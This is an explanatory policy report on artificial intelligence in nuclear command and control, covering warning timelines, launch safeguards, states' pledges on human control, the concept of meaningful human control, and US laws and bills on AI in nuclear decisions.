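# Human Control and Responsibility for AI in Nuclear Command and Control: Proposed Requirements

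## How nuclear command and control works and where AI enters it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, inform leaders, and authenticate orders and carry them to nuclear forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each has some form of NC3. Governments that have addressed the question say humans will keep control of these weapons as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through their armed forces. The scope of that promise, and who is responsible when something goes wrong, depend on how NC3 tasks are divided between software and people.

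The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing note for members of Congress, cites an estimate that it comprises 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernising them to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. AI is a practical question partly because engineers are now choosing new software for existing tasks as part of this work.

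In American doctrine, nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and NC3 is the staff and systems that make it possible. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025) lists the five functions of NC2: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once a decision is made. Much of this work goes on year-round without time pressure. The president has sole authority to decide, which a 1948 conclusion of the National Security Council first put in writing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Generals may advise the president, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the order, according to a Congressional Research Service note on launch authority.

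### One warning, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the fullest public timetable, beginning when Russia fires missiles at the United States. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer who later campaigned for decades against the haste of the system. His figures are one expert's reconstruction of procedures that remain classified.

A ballistic missile burns its engines for four to seven minutes. About one minute in, American infrared satellites detect the exhaust heat and pass the data at once to several warning centres. These include NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command for aerospace warning, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the nuclear forces. By minute four, the crews there must rate their confidence that a missile threatens North America as none, medium or high.

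Part of what the crews do in those three minutes is public. In 2018 the Nautilus Institute obtained a redacted 2011 STRATCOM instruction on missile warning, which *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines in detail. Newer rules may have replaced it. The instruction divides warning into detection (distinguishing a launch from aurora, solar glare and known satellites), discrimination (working out whether the missile is heading somewhere that matters) and notification (telling the command centres). Crews and engineers can adjust how often the system produces anomalous reports but, according to the instruction, can never eliminate them.

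If confidence is medium or high, staff contact the president between minutes four and nine and dial advisers into a conference. Blair notes that some advisers fail to join in time, in both exercises and real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The STRATCOM commander then has about a minute to describe the threat, the response options and the likely casualties, and to recommend a response. Ground radars, the second kind of sensor, detect the missiles in mid-flight between minutes ten and fifteen, after the president's first briefing. Until then, the warning relies on satellites alone.

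By about minute 17, the president has to choose. Authentication takes half a minute. An officer at the Pentagon issues a challenge, and the president answers from a card of codes. The Pentagon war room then writes and sends the order, which is half the length of a tweet. It contains the launch time, the chosen plan, codes that unlock the weapons, and codes that prove the message is genuine. Crews check those codes between minutes 20 and 22, and the land-based missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes. Russian warheads begin to land between minutes 27 and 30. American submarines begin firing several minutes after that, and bombers release their weapons hours later. According to Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, nobody can call the order back once it has gone out.

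Experts differ on how much of this half hour the president has to decide. Blair's timetable leaves about seven minutes after the first briefing. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of under ten. Lewis subtracts the time needed to rule out a false alarm and still launch the silo missiles, which leaves two or three minutes at best. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, estimates that the launch process itself takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. All of these figures assume missiles from Russian territory. A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in about fifteen minutes, before the president would have made a decision under Blair's timetable.

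The tight timetable of minutes applies to only one choice, whether to fire the silo missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, points out that a decision on nuclear use may take minutes, hours or days depending on the crisis, and that a president can always decline to fire and keep gathering information. Submarines at sea would survive a first strike, and the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack (Dumbacher, *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*). But the silos and the command system are vulnerable, as the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* stresses, and the equipment and crews have to be ready to fire the silo missiles in time as long as that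 choice stays open.

Other states have different arrangements, and outsiders know much less about them. China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds and alert a command centre in three to four minutes, according to Andrew Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese forces. Those times are close to the ones Blair gives for the United States. India's prime minister has a nuclear "suitcase" linked through dedicated satellite channels, Blair said in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. Russia inherited Perimeter, a partly automated system for retaliating after the loss of its leaders. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so it has less reason to act quickly than a state that could lose missiles in silos.

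### Always when ordered, never otherwise

Designers of NC3 must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never go off in any other circumstances. In ChinaTalk's 2026 podcast *Nukes and AI*, former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi divides the measures for doing this into positive controls, which ensure that a genuine order produces a launch, and negative controls, which prevent anything else from producing one.

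The two demands conflict because every extra check reduces the chance of a mistaken launch but adds a point at which a valid order can stall. American warning crews settle this conflict differently for different threats. Short-range missiles give troops in a war zone very little time, so commanders there accept more false reports in exchange for speed, as Hayes shows. The same satellites also warn of attacks on the United States, but those warnings have to be unambiguous.

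Older safeguards do much to prevent the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to act together to handle or launch a weapon. It does not apply to the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Warning stations have a weaker version of the rule. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, before a missile report goes out to regional commands. This protects against an accidental press but not a mistaken judgement, and a site commander may reduce the requirement to one action in a crisis.

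The second safeguard is a coded lock, called a permissive action link. The United States has fitted these locks since the 1960s, according to Dumbacher. A weapon cannot be used until someone enters the right code, which the crew receives in the launch order in Blair's timetable.

The third safeguard is called dual phenomenology. Before reporting an attack, warning staff look for confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight on high cloud, for example, may falsely trigger a heat sensor but will not return a radar echo.

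Requiring two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack reduces false alarms but increases the number of real attacks missed. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each kind raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand and misses one real attack in a hundred. If the causes of the false alarms are unrelated, both kinds will raise one on the same day only once in a million days, a thousand times less often than either alone. But about two real attacks in a hundred will go unconfirmed, roughly double the number either kind would miss alone, because a miss by either is enough to withhold confirmation.

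The benefit of a second confirmation depends on the two sources being unrelated. A common-mode failure is a single fault that defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. If one computer merges the satellite and radar data before anyone sees them, a fault in that computer can produce two false confirmations at once.

Chinese practice may differ most on dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China probably has no firm requirement for it, despite having built both kinds of sensor. They point to Chinese research on using machine learning to combine the sensor data into a single verdict, which makes it harder to trace a detection to the sensor that made it. They also report praise for a director at a missile-force research academy who removed security measures that slowed command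 and control. Their evidence is mostly technical papers and textbooks, and they acknowledge that no outsider can be confident about China's actual rules.

### Rules, learned patterns and language models

"AI" covers quite different kinds of software. NC3 has depended on computers for decades, and most of its software is rule-based automation, in which programmers write out the instructions. The 2011 instruction contains an example. Warning data travel over a fast link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and a program discards the second copy of each message so that nobody counts one missile twice. If the program's output is wrong, an engineer can in principle trace the steps that produced it and find the faulty one.

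In machine learning, by contrast, developers give a program many examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. The program then applies those parameters to new data. It may perform far better than anything a programmer could write by hand, but nobody can work out its rules by reading the parameters. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, adds that the method is fundamentally statistical, so it finds correlations but cannot by itself identify their causes.

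Nuclear warning models would also be hard to train because no country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles. A developer would have to use test launches and simulations, and hope that a real attack looked similar. Dumbacher calls generating good training data a notable challenge.

Large language models are machine-learning systems trained on enormous amounts of text. They generate text, so they can summarise reports, answer questions and draft options. Agents are systems, often built on such models, that also take actions in other software with little or no human direction. In September 2025 Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, called language models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for tasks like intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. Judgements about brittleness go out of date quickly as models improve, but opacity is a longer-standing problem across machine learning.

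### What AI could do, and what is known to be in use

There is little public evidence on current use, and it has shifted within a year. In mid-2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* stated that nobody outside government knew how any particular country used AI for specific purposes in nuclear command. A few months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures.

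In March 2026 the commander of STRATCOM said that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and that they help staff interpret vast streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), by Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, quotes the remark as a sign of growing danger. Kimball leads an organisation that campaigns for arms control, and the remark only partly supports his reading. It shows that the command has not kept its distance from AI, but the commander was speaking about a department-wide drive for an "AI-first" workforce and named no system. STRATCOM's staff could use AI heavily for analysis and office work without any AI in the chain from warning satellites to missile silos.

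Three months later, however, the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office work. The only area of progress they named inside NC3 was cybersecurity. Dumbacher similarly says that most upgrades in the modernisation programme replace analogue equipment with digital without adding machine learning, and that the likely exceptions are nuclear planning, the merging of intelligence data, and early warning.

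Set against the stages of a warning, the position looks like this.

| Stage (minutes after launch, on Blair's clock) | What AI could do | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and assessment (1 to 4, radar from 10) | Pick launches out of background noise; merge satellite and radar data | Dumbacher thinks machine learning likely here; Richter and Tom cite Chinese research. No confirmed use |
| Conference and briefing (4 to 10) | Summarise the situation; suggest or rank responses; keep track of which targets remain | STRATCOM's general statement about data analysis. No named system |
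| Decision (10 to 17) | Advise the leader | No serious public proposal to hand over the choice itself |
| Authentication and transmission (17 to 20) | Watch the networks for intruders | Cybersecurity work on NC3, according to Scharre and Depp |
| Execution (20 onwards) | Guide a weapon, or let it find its own target | No such autonomy in US nuclear delivery systems, Vaddi told ChinaTalk |
| Peacetime upkeep and planning | Predict which parts will fail; work out flight paths | Dumbacher thinks planning a likely use. No confirmed details |

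None of these accounts places a language model inside NC3.

Much of the information about AI in NC3 is secret. No nuclear-armed state has published a list of the AI systems in its NC3, their error rates, or the tests they have passed. STRATCOM blacked out two important parts of the American record: the measures it uses to grade its warning system, and the details of how warning would continue if both of its main processing sites failed. Even less is public about the other nuclear states, so "no confirmed use" in the table does not necessarily mean "no use".

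People who know the system disagree about whether AI in these places is a good thing. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, told ChinaTalk that "no AI in NC3" is the wrong slogan and that AI has to run throughout the system, except in the decision to use nuclear weapons. His colleague Vaddi argues that software gives the president longer to think if it detects an attack sooner, or merges reports in seconds when staff would need minutes. When the president has seven minutes or less, that extra time is valuable, but only if the software is right and leaders use the time to think.

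Shanahan worries most about AI used outside NC3. Intelligence agencies and conventional forces already use AI, for instance to recognise objects in images, and their reports inform what a president is told in a crisis. An analyst might draft an assessment with a language model, a second office might build on it, and by the time it reaches the nuclear planners, nobody may know that AI was involved. A ban on AI within NC3 would not prevent this. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

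### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over an automated action. A human is in the loop when the system cannot take the action until a person authorises it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and no person can intervene before the action takes effect.

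The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" each describe a person's role in one action, and a single warning involves many actions. Satellites send their data to the warning centres instantly, with no one approving each transmission, so people are out of the loop for that step, and few would object. An operator who must press a button before a missile report goes out is in the loop for that report. If the software instead sent the report automatically and gave the operator a cancel button, the operator would be on the loop. The president is in the loop for the launch order. Whether a system has a human in the loop therefore depends on which action is meant.

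Decision support, meaning software that informs or advises the person who decides, does not change whether a system is labeled "human in the loop." The label applies equally to a president who orders a launch based on an AI's recommendation and one who decides without AI.

### Three kinds of failure

A technical malfunction, the most familiar kind of failure, occurs when a part stops working as designed, such as when a sensor goes dead, a link drops or a program crashes. STRATCOM plans for such failures. Warning stations must immediately report any loss of capability that lasts, or looks likely to last, longer than two minutes. Hayes mentions past fires, power cuts and flooding at STRATCOM's headquarters.

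A wrong output is harder to notice when the system is working as built, because nothing has broken. In 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which processed the simulated attack as a real one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI merging the sensor data would almost certainly have reached the same conclusion, since a realistic tape supplies all the data a real attack would. Only someone able to look beyond the data could tell the difference. Machine learning makes this kind of failure routine, in the sense that a model that is right 99 times in 100 is still performing to specification when it is wrong the other time.

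The remaining kind is a breakdown between person and machine, in which the equipment works and the people believe they are doing their jobs, but the combination fails. An operator may trust a display too much (automation bias) or ignore a correct alert after a run of false ones. Blair says he knows of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

These causes of error can be difficult to tell apart afterward. The 2011 instruction sorts reporting errors by their result: a false report, a missed launch, a double report of one missile, or a missile of the wrong type. A single false report could come from a damaged sensor, from glare that a working sensor registered as a rocket, or from a tired operator who released the wrong message. The report would look the same in each case, so an investigator would need records of what the software showed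 and what the operator did to identify the cause.

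## What "a human in the loop" means

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed, in varying terms, the principle that people should control nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects their statements and describes a "broad but loose consensus". It lists no statements from Israel or North Korea. Some statements cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the information that reaches a leader beforehand and the steps that carry out the order.

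The phrase "in the loop" fits nuclear command awkwardly. The US Department of Defense's 2012 definition concerns weapons, under which a human is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise each target. A missile-warning computer engages no targets, so the definition doesn't cover what a human in its loop would do. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), the phrase has historically meant in nuclear command that people check and analyse what the systems report, deal with technical faults, and make the launch decision. A state could let the checking lapse but leave the launch decision to people, and still claim to have a human in the loop.

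### The wording of the pledges

The fullest promise is in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a joint paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for a review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT). The table lists it with the others, in date order except for Pakistan's undated statement. The Russian wording is an unofficial translation.

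| Statement | Central words | Information before | Decision | Execution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Not mentioned | Covered | Arguably covered |
| US, UK and French paper, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Covered | Implied | Covered |
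| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Covered | Covered (the president decides) | Covered |
| US-China affirmation, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | Not mentioned | Only through humans' "ultimate responsibility" | Covered |
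| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Covered | Covered (the president decides) | Covered |
| Russian report to the same conference, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Covered | Unclear |
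| French report to the same conference, 2026 | Refers back to the 2022 joint paper | Covered | Implied | Covered |
| Pakistan, reply to General Assembly resolution 79/239 | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |

The Nuclear Posture Review requires a human in the loop for every critical action but does not say which actions are critical. The 2026 American report drops the words "all actions critical to". This could broaden the requirement, since officials could no longer exempt a step by calling it minor. But the new wording could also be read as requiring only one person somewhere in the process of informing a decision and one somewhere in the process of executing it.

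The joint paper's promise of "control and involvement" is looser than "in the loop", because a government could fairly say that an officer who is only on the loop is involved and has control.

Britain's phrase instead concerns politicians' control of the weapons, not how they get their information. Saltini (2023), in *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, writes that the British government asserts this control in its official papers without exploring there how AI might enter nuclear weapons systems. The Chinese sentence does not mention nuclear weapons.

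Russia's statement appears to be new. A fuller translation in Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* includes the point that the Russian president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the newsletter's author knows of no earlier Russian commitment of this kind. Pakistan says "some states" have promised meaningful human control, but no other statement in the table uses "meaningful" in its central words. Pakistan and the three Western powers also endorsed a 2024 summit document on military AI that repeats the joint paper's formula almost word for word.

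US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the most recent understanding after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. He said they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. China's state news agency quoted Xi as wanting AI to stay "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work, as Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes. Bessent's wording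 is broader than the 2024 affirmation because it covers all military decisions, but it is also weaker because it has AI making the decision and a person only "involved" in it.

### Five cases

Governments have not settled how these sentences apply in practice. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), it is unclear whether the United States and China have done anything to follow up their 2024 affirmation. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in November 2026, but it has no date, venue or agenda (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). The verdicts on the following cases therefore rest on the wording alone.

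Suppose an AI model that reads infrared satellite data raises the only alarm. Radar has not yet confirmed it, and the warning crew have no display that would have let them spot the launch themselves. A pledge that covers only the launch decision allows this, since a leader still decides. The joint paper and the Nuclear Posture Review also cover steps critical to informing that decision, and few are more critical than the alarm. But they require only a person at that step, not a second source. A duty officer who releases the model's report is in the loop even if the officer cannot tell whether it is true. Only a report that went out with no person able to hold it back would clearly break the promise. Another clause of the joint paper may be more useful here. It commits the three governments to giving leaders "sufficient time to gather information" in a crisis, which is hard to reconcile with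 acting on an unconfirmed alarm.

Now suppose the alarm is real, and software ranks the possible responses on the president's screen. The clause requiring human involvement in "informing" the decision adds something only if someone other than the president, such as the commander of STRATCOM, must check the ranking and be free to change it. If the president's own reading of the screen counted, every decision made by a person would satisfy the clause. Even with that check, an option the software ranked last may never come up in a briefing that lasts about a minute.

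Peacetime planning is easier because officers can spend months reviewing a strike plan that AI has drafted, and every pledge in the table allows this. The plan matters to both information and execution, since it fixes the choices a president will see and the instructions the crews will follow. Among the shorter pledges, India's may be the most demanding for planning. It covers decisions "regarding nuclear weapons", which include choosing a target, so people would have to make that choice. The US-China affirmation covers only the decision to use the weapons.

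These promises may not cover plans for conventional war. In 2024 the Arms Control Association described a hypothetical crisis in which software drafts a limited conventional attack and, because of poor code or incomplete training data, gives too little weight to the risk of escalation. The attack then hits the enemy's nuclear command facilities. Nobody has decided to use a nuclear weapon, so no pledge in the table clearly applies, although Bessent's unwritten version would.

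Authentication comes after the decision, so pledges that cover only the decision would not apply if software replaced the officers who verify the president's identity and the launch order. Authentication is surely critical to execution, so the Nuclear Posture Review would require a person to approve the software's result. On the narrow reading of the 2026 American report, the crew that fires the missile would satisfy the requirement for human involvement. Congress uses the phrase "positive human actions" for this stage in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The British and Chinese wordings also raise a concern about forgery. If software accepted a forged order, Britain's politicians would lose control and China would face an unauthorised action. A state worried mainly about forgery might prefer software if it caught more forgeries than a tired officer would.

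The hardest case is a leader who authorises in advance a launch that a machine will trigger. The order might be to fire if contact with the capital is lost and sensors register nuclear explosions. A defender can say that a human made the decision, but a critic can reply that the leader chose a rule and the machine determined when to apply it. The American pledges and the joint paper bar the arrangement, since no person takes part in establishing the facts or carrying out the order. Britain's "at all times" wording also bars it, unless political leaders can still cancel the launch. British prime ministers do leave sealed instructions on each missile submarine in case the government is destroyed, but a commander opens the letter and acts on it. The US-China affirmation and the Russian wording can be read either way, and the Russian wording does not obviously rule out a system like Perimeter.

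In the next table, "with a check" means the wording allows the case only if a person reviews the software's output and can reject it. "Arguable" means the wording can be read as either allowing the case or ruling it out.

| Pledge | AI raises only alarm | AI ranks options | AI drafts plan | Software authenticates | Machine triggers launch authorised in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK strategy, 2022 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Barred unless leaders can cancel |
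| Joint paper, 2022, and French report, 2026 | With a check | With a check | With a check | With a check | Barred |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | With a check | With a check | With a check | With a check | Barred |
| US-China affirmation, 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable |
| China's white paper, 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable |
| India, 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | With a check | Allowed | Arguable |
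| US report, 2026 | With a check | With a check | With a check | Arguable | Barred |
| Russian report, 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable |
| Pakistan | Arguable | Arguable | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable |

The word "meaningful" distinguishes Pakistan's row from the US-China one. A leader who acts on an alarm that nobody can check has made a decision, but may not have had meaningful control over it.

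### Meaningful human control

A signature could satisfy most of the checks in that table, even if the person signing could not have caught a mistake. The idea of meaningful human control is meant to close this loophole. It came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, in which the campaign group Article 36 distinguished meaningful from perfunctory control in 2013. Broadly, a person has meaningful control if they understand the situation, can change the outcome and can be held to account for it.

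The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the idea more precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by setting two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if the reasons for acting changed. "System" here means the whole arrangement of people, machines and procedures. The second, tracing, is that someone can trace the outcome to at least one designer or operator who understands what the system can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

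The 1979 training tape incident illustrates the tracking condition. With the tape loaded, the warning computer would have reported an attack whether or not any missile was in the air, so the computer alone failed the condition. The larger system met it because the people around the computer established that no attack was under way.

Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person at every step. The coded lock on a weapon helps with tracking even when nobody is watching it, because it blocks unauthorised use. A person at the last step does not guarantee that either condition is met. The duty officer who releases an alarm without being able to judge it contributes nothing to tracking, and tracing is satisfied only if somebody else, perhaps an engineer, understood how the model could go wrong.

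An arrangement can also meet one condition and fail the other. If a leader signs an advance authorisation knowing exactly how the trigger works, the arrangement satisfies tracing but fails tracking, because the machine responds only to the conditions on its list. If the explosions were an accident at a domestic base, the leader would have good reason to hold fire, but the machine would fire anyway. A strike plan may instead be weak on tracing. The plan as a whole may match the government's aims, but if officers approved thousands of targets and routes in bulk, perhaps nobody understood why the software included a particular target or route.

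Both conditions have difficulties. Tracking depends on whose reasons count. A system that carried out a president's unprovoked attack would track that president's reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean morally relevant reasons, which rules out this example, but someone must still decide what morality requires of a nuclear force. Tracing depends on how much understanding is enough. No president understands the inside of a neural network, and few could explain how radar works. A president plausibly needs to know how often the system errs and in what circumstances, but even a warning model's developers know this only from tests and simulations.

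### Extending the idea to warning and advice

Meaningful human control was designed as a requirement for weapons that pick their own targets. A warning model picks no targets and a person always decides, but *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that this does not meet the requirement. The paper gives people three jobs around a weapon: to catch its failures, to be answerable for its effects, and to exercise moral judgement. Decision support puts the first job most at risk, because a hurried person who sees only the machine's conclusion may have no way to catch its mistakes.

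They start from a 2021 position of the International Committee of the Red Cross. People using an autonomous weapon must be able to tell whether it is confined to legitimate military targets, and to intervene if it is not. For decision support they propose a parallel test, under which the people who decide must be able to do four things:

- assess whether what the system reports is true
- form a considered and well-informed judgement of its recommendations
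- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them
- filter the system's information and advice.

The duty officer with the lone alarm fails at the first of these.

In discussing nuclear early warning, one of their two main examples, they dispute the argument that AI gives leaders more time. A model's accuracy in testing is an average, so it cannot show whether a particular alarm is real. Researchers who deliberately attack such models have found errors that no human observer would make. The models are also opaque, so finding out why one has raised an alarm takes time. With so much at stake, staff have to check each alarm, which may use up the minutes that the software saved.

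Whether checking the model's warning uses up the time gained by faster detection depends on when staff do the checking. Ground radar cannot detect the missiles until about minute ten, so staff who question the model before then may be using time they would otherwise spend waiting. Crews also had to check the older software's alarms, so only the extra time needed to check an opaque model counts against the gain. Amoroso and colleagues give no figure for that extra time. They show that a gain in detection speed cannot simply be added to the leader's time, but not that the net gain is zero.

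The four-part test is also stricter than it first appears. Seven minutes after a one-minute briefing is very little time for a considered judgement about nuclear war, with or without AI, so launching under attack as the United States could carry it out today would fail a strict reading of the test. Critics of that option would welcome the result, but a government that means to keep it would have to accept a weaker standard for the president and have the warning crews do most of the checking. Amoroso and colleagues recommend interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes points, which conflicts directly with the timetable for firing silo missiles.

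### Russia's objection to the vocabulary

Russia accepts the principle of human control but rejects much of the language used to discuss it. In comments on General Assembly resolution 79/239, which concerns military AI, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said that the human who decides to use force bears the responsibility. It opposed including "meaningful human control" in international agreements, along with phrases such as "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and the words predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. According to the Arms Control Association's summary of the comments, Russia objected because none of these terms has a clear definition in international law.

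The objection has some force. Two states could both promise meaningful human control, with one meaning the four-part test and the other meaning only that a president gives the launch order. Each could then accuse the other of cheating, and they would have no agreed definition to settle the dispute.

One reply draws on Amoroso and colleagues, who argue that existing international law can already be read as requiring meaningful control over decision support, whether or not any treaty uses the phrase. A state may use force in self-defence only if it is necessary, proportionate and an immediate response to an attack. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, and left open only an extreme case in which a state's survival was at stake. Someone has to judge whether those conditions hold, and they cannot do so from an alarm they have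 no way to assess. On this view, duties that Russia already accepts determine what "meaningful" control requires.

This is an interpretation, and no court has adopted it. The Court was so divided over its 1996 opinion that its president had to use his casting vote, and lawyers still dispute what follows when a state honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack. But the terms Russia used in its 2026 report, "decisive role" and "strict oversight", have no settled legal meaning either. Lawyers also disagree on exactly how much force is proportionate, yet states have kept that word in their law for generations.

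The objection is a good reason to define the term before relying on it, but it doesn't justify leaving the subject out of agreements. Negotiators could avoid the disputed phrase by writing down what must happen. For example, they could agree that a warning centre may not send out a report of an attack until a named officer has examined data from a second kind of sensor. Russia's complaint about undefined terms would not apply to a rule like that, though Russia might well raise other objections.

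## Rules adopted and proposed

The public rules on AI in nuclear command are much less specific than a requirement that a named officer examine data from a second sensor. Those in force are mostly policy statements and political declarations, with no penalty for breaking them. The strictest bans are in American bills that Congress has not passed, and the broadest demand is in a UN resolution that no nuclear-armed state voted for.

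### American rules already in force

Congress addressed the subject directly in Section 1638 of the FY2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets military policy. It hoped AI would secure communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient, and improve the computer models that help maintain the stockpile. It also declared a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it named were the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use.

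A positive human action is a deliberate act by a person without which a nuclear order cannot take effect, such as a crew member turning a launch key. The policy therefore protects the end of the process, but it does not require anyone to check an AI's warning, or its ranking of the options, before the president relies on it. The policy applies to the whole federal government, but the word "should" creates no duty and Congress attached no penalty. Officials who ignored it would risk little more than hard questions at a hearing or a budget cut.

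Defense Department Directive 3000.09, an internal order on autonomy in weapons last updated in January 2023, is stricter but covers less. It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe the review procedure in *The NDAA*. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar group of three must approve it again before the forces use it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. The fiscal 2026 defence act requires the department to tell Congress of any waiver within 30 days.

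The Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, interprets "appropriate levels of human judgment" as allowing a person to assess the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon and then leave it to operate without manual control. The directive is a poor fit for most of NC3, because a model that analyzes satellite data neither selects nor engages targets. Staff who disregard the directive answer to their superiors, as they would for any internal order.

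The executive can also change the directive at will. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and two other advocacy groups complained about this in a 3 June letter to Congress and said that nobody had defined the key phrase. Two days later President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

The fiscal 2026 act also requires the department to assess its AI models against a common standard. The standard is due in June 2027, and assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so a warning model with a small crew could fall below that threshold. Basumallik and colleagues make the general point that some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential uses, may have very few users.

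Statutory limits became more important in January 2026, when Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told the department to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) cites unease about such changes as a reason for that year's surge in bills. Under such a contract, a supplier can object only to uses the law forbids. Section 1638 forbids nothing, so it would not help a company that refused to let its model transmit launch orders.

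### Bills to keep AI out of a launch

In 2023, members of Congress from both parties proposed a firmer rule, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system "not subject to meaningful human control". Its backers included Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, and the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker lists 20 Democratic and five Republican co-sponsors. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

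Congress usually controls the armed forces by withholding money, and officials who violate a funding ban can face discipline or, in theory, prosecution. But a ban on funding the launch itself would do little, because punishing anyone after a launch would be pointless. A funding ban has more effect when it stops the department from building or buying the system.

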